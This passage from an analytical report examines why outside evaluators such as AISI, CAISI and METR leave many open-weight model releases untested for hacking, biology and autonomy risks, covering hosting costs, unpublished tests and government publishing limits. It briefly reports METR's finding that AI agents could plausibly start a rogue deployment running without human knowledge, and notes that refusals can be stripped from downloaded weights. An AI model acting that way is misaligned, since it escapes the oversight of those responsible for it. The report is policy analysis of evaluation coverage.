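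Hosting a very large model is expensive for a volunteer but not for an institute. DeepSeek V4 Pro's files take up 865 gigabytes, and one server with eight H200 chips has about 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so the model fits with some room to spare. If each chip rents for $4 an hour, which is an assumed price, a week costs

8 × $4 × 24 × 7 ≈ $5,400

By comparison, IFP's figure of $350,000 a year for a technical employee is about $6,700 a week. Finishing many long runs quickly would take several servers, and larger models would need more memory. Even so, the engineers who set up the model and read its logs are likely to cost more than the machines. In its estimate for CAISI, IFP adds only 8% for computing on top of the cost of staff and overhead.

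METR could therefore solve the data problem for open-weight models by renting servers and running the weights itself. This would take more engineering time than using an existing host, so limited capacity is also part of the problem here.

### Tests without published results

A release marked "None found" may still have been tested. In mid-2026, AISI disclosed that it had measured the hacking ability of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, but gave no scores for individual models. Six open-weight releases on the list come from those months: DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B, R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3-235B Thinking and V3.1. CAISI's records show that it also ran Qwen3-235B on hacking tasks, and its work on K2.5 probably included hacking.

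The effect on coverage can be estimated by supposing that AISI tested all six and that both institutes published every result.

| Coverage of the 29 releases | Published | If these results were public |
|---|---|---|
| Any serious outside test | 21 (72%) | 23 (79%) |
| Hacking | 16 (55%) | 20 (69%) |
| Biology | 7 (24%) | 7 (24%) |
| Autonomy | 6 (21%) | 6 (21%) |

These known but unpublished tests would close part of the hacking gap but none of the gaps in biology and autonomy. Other private tests could change those figures, but outsiders cannot count them.

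Unpublished testing in the United States may have grown since June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports while the government carried out a new executive order. The order, dated June 2, tells the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of advanced models, according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). It also lets the head of the NSA decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing, arguing in part that its work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

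During the pause, CAISI still published assessments of three Chinese models between July and September. But in September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had also not released the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August. By November, CAISI's staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings, while others hope that the connection will bring the center more money and influence. If the US government published no report on a model in late 2026, that is very weak evidence that it did not test the model.

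### Is it reasonable to skip models behind the frontier?

There is a serious case for testing only the best models. If the strongest closed model can't carry out a dangerous task, a weaker one almost certainly can't either, so testing the strongest gives a rough upper limit for the rest. A model that is months behind also seems to add little risk, because better ones already exist. Evaluators with limited staff therefore have reason to start with the models where a new danger would first appear.

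The upper limit that frontier models set for open-weight models is reassuring only while the frontier models do badly. In hacking, they no longer did badly in April 2026, when AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps it had measured. Once the best closed models are dangerous, defenders need to know when models with similar abilities will be free to download, and retesting the closed models won't show this. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, they would reach April's level between August and November. AISI has declined to predict whether they would, so the only way to find out was to test the open-weight models.

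Comparing an open-weight model with a stronger closed one is also misleading if it assumes that an attacker could use both in the same way. No company can monitor the use of downloaded weights, stop users from removing the model's refusals, or recall the weights. A release eight months behind the frontier can still give criminals new capabilities if it is better than what they could already download.

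The same objection applies to autonomy. METR's spring assessment found that AI agents at the four companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR was reassured partly because the agents could not withstand a high-priority effort by the company to shut them down. That reassurance does not extend to a copy on a stranger's server, where no company is in a position to make that effort, although a weaker model may be less able to start a rogue deployment.

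The argument also depends on a model's general rank predicting its ability in each area. CAISI's own scores are a reason to doubt this, because V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.6 in mathematics but was far behind it in hacking. A model could also be unremarkable overall but unusually good at biology. Price also matters, because many cheap attempts can make up for some unreliability.

A narrower version of the argument holds up. Testers can reasonably skip a full study of a model that is weaker than existing open-weight models in every dangerous area and no cheaper or easier to run, but they need some test results to know that a model fits this description. A short run on public hacking and biology tests would often be enough, with a full study only for models that come close to the best open-weight score. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough,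 which should shorten this kind of screening. *ExploitBench* in effect screened MiniMax M2.7 for hacking and found that it could rarely even trigger a known bug. Kimi K2.5 would have needed the full study.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would be a dated list from each institute of every model it has tested and the risk areas it covered. This would show how many of the gaps are tests that were run but not published, and it would give attackers little help because it would not need to include scores. For most of the remaining gaps, a short reason for skipping the model, such as no staff, no suitable host or low expected risk, would show whether the cause was capacity or priorities.

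CAISI's 2027 budget could help show whether capacity or priorities better explain the gaps. If capacity is the main limit, an increase to $28 million should lead the center to test Alibaba's and MiniMax's models, and to test biology as well as hacking. If it tests the same few developers' models more often, priorities are the better explanation. The comparison would have to include private tests, because the publishing restrictions could hide an increase in testing. CAISI also may not get the money. The House's draft would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programs from $843.9 million to $725.4 million, so an increase for CAISI would have to come out of a smaller total.

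The share of METR's staff time that goes to work inside companies would help show whether lack of capacity explains the gaps in its coverage. If that share stays level while its staff grows, and METR still adds no Chinese models to its log, that explanation becomes less convincing.

Outsiders can more easily check whether access explains the delays, by comparing how soon closed and open-weight models that rank about equally at release are tested. An early case is Muse Spark Open, which still had no known outside hazard test on December 6. If its delay continues into 2027, private weights can't have been the only obstacle to testing.
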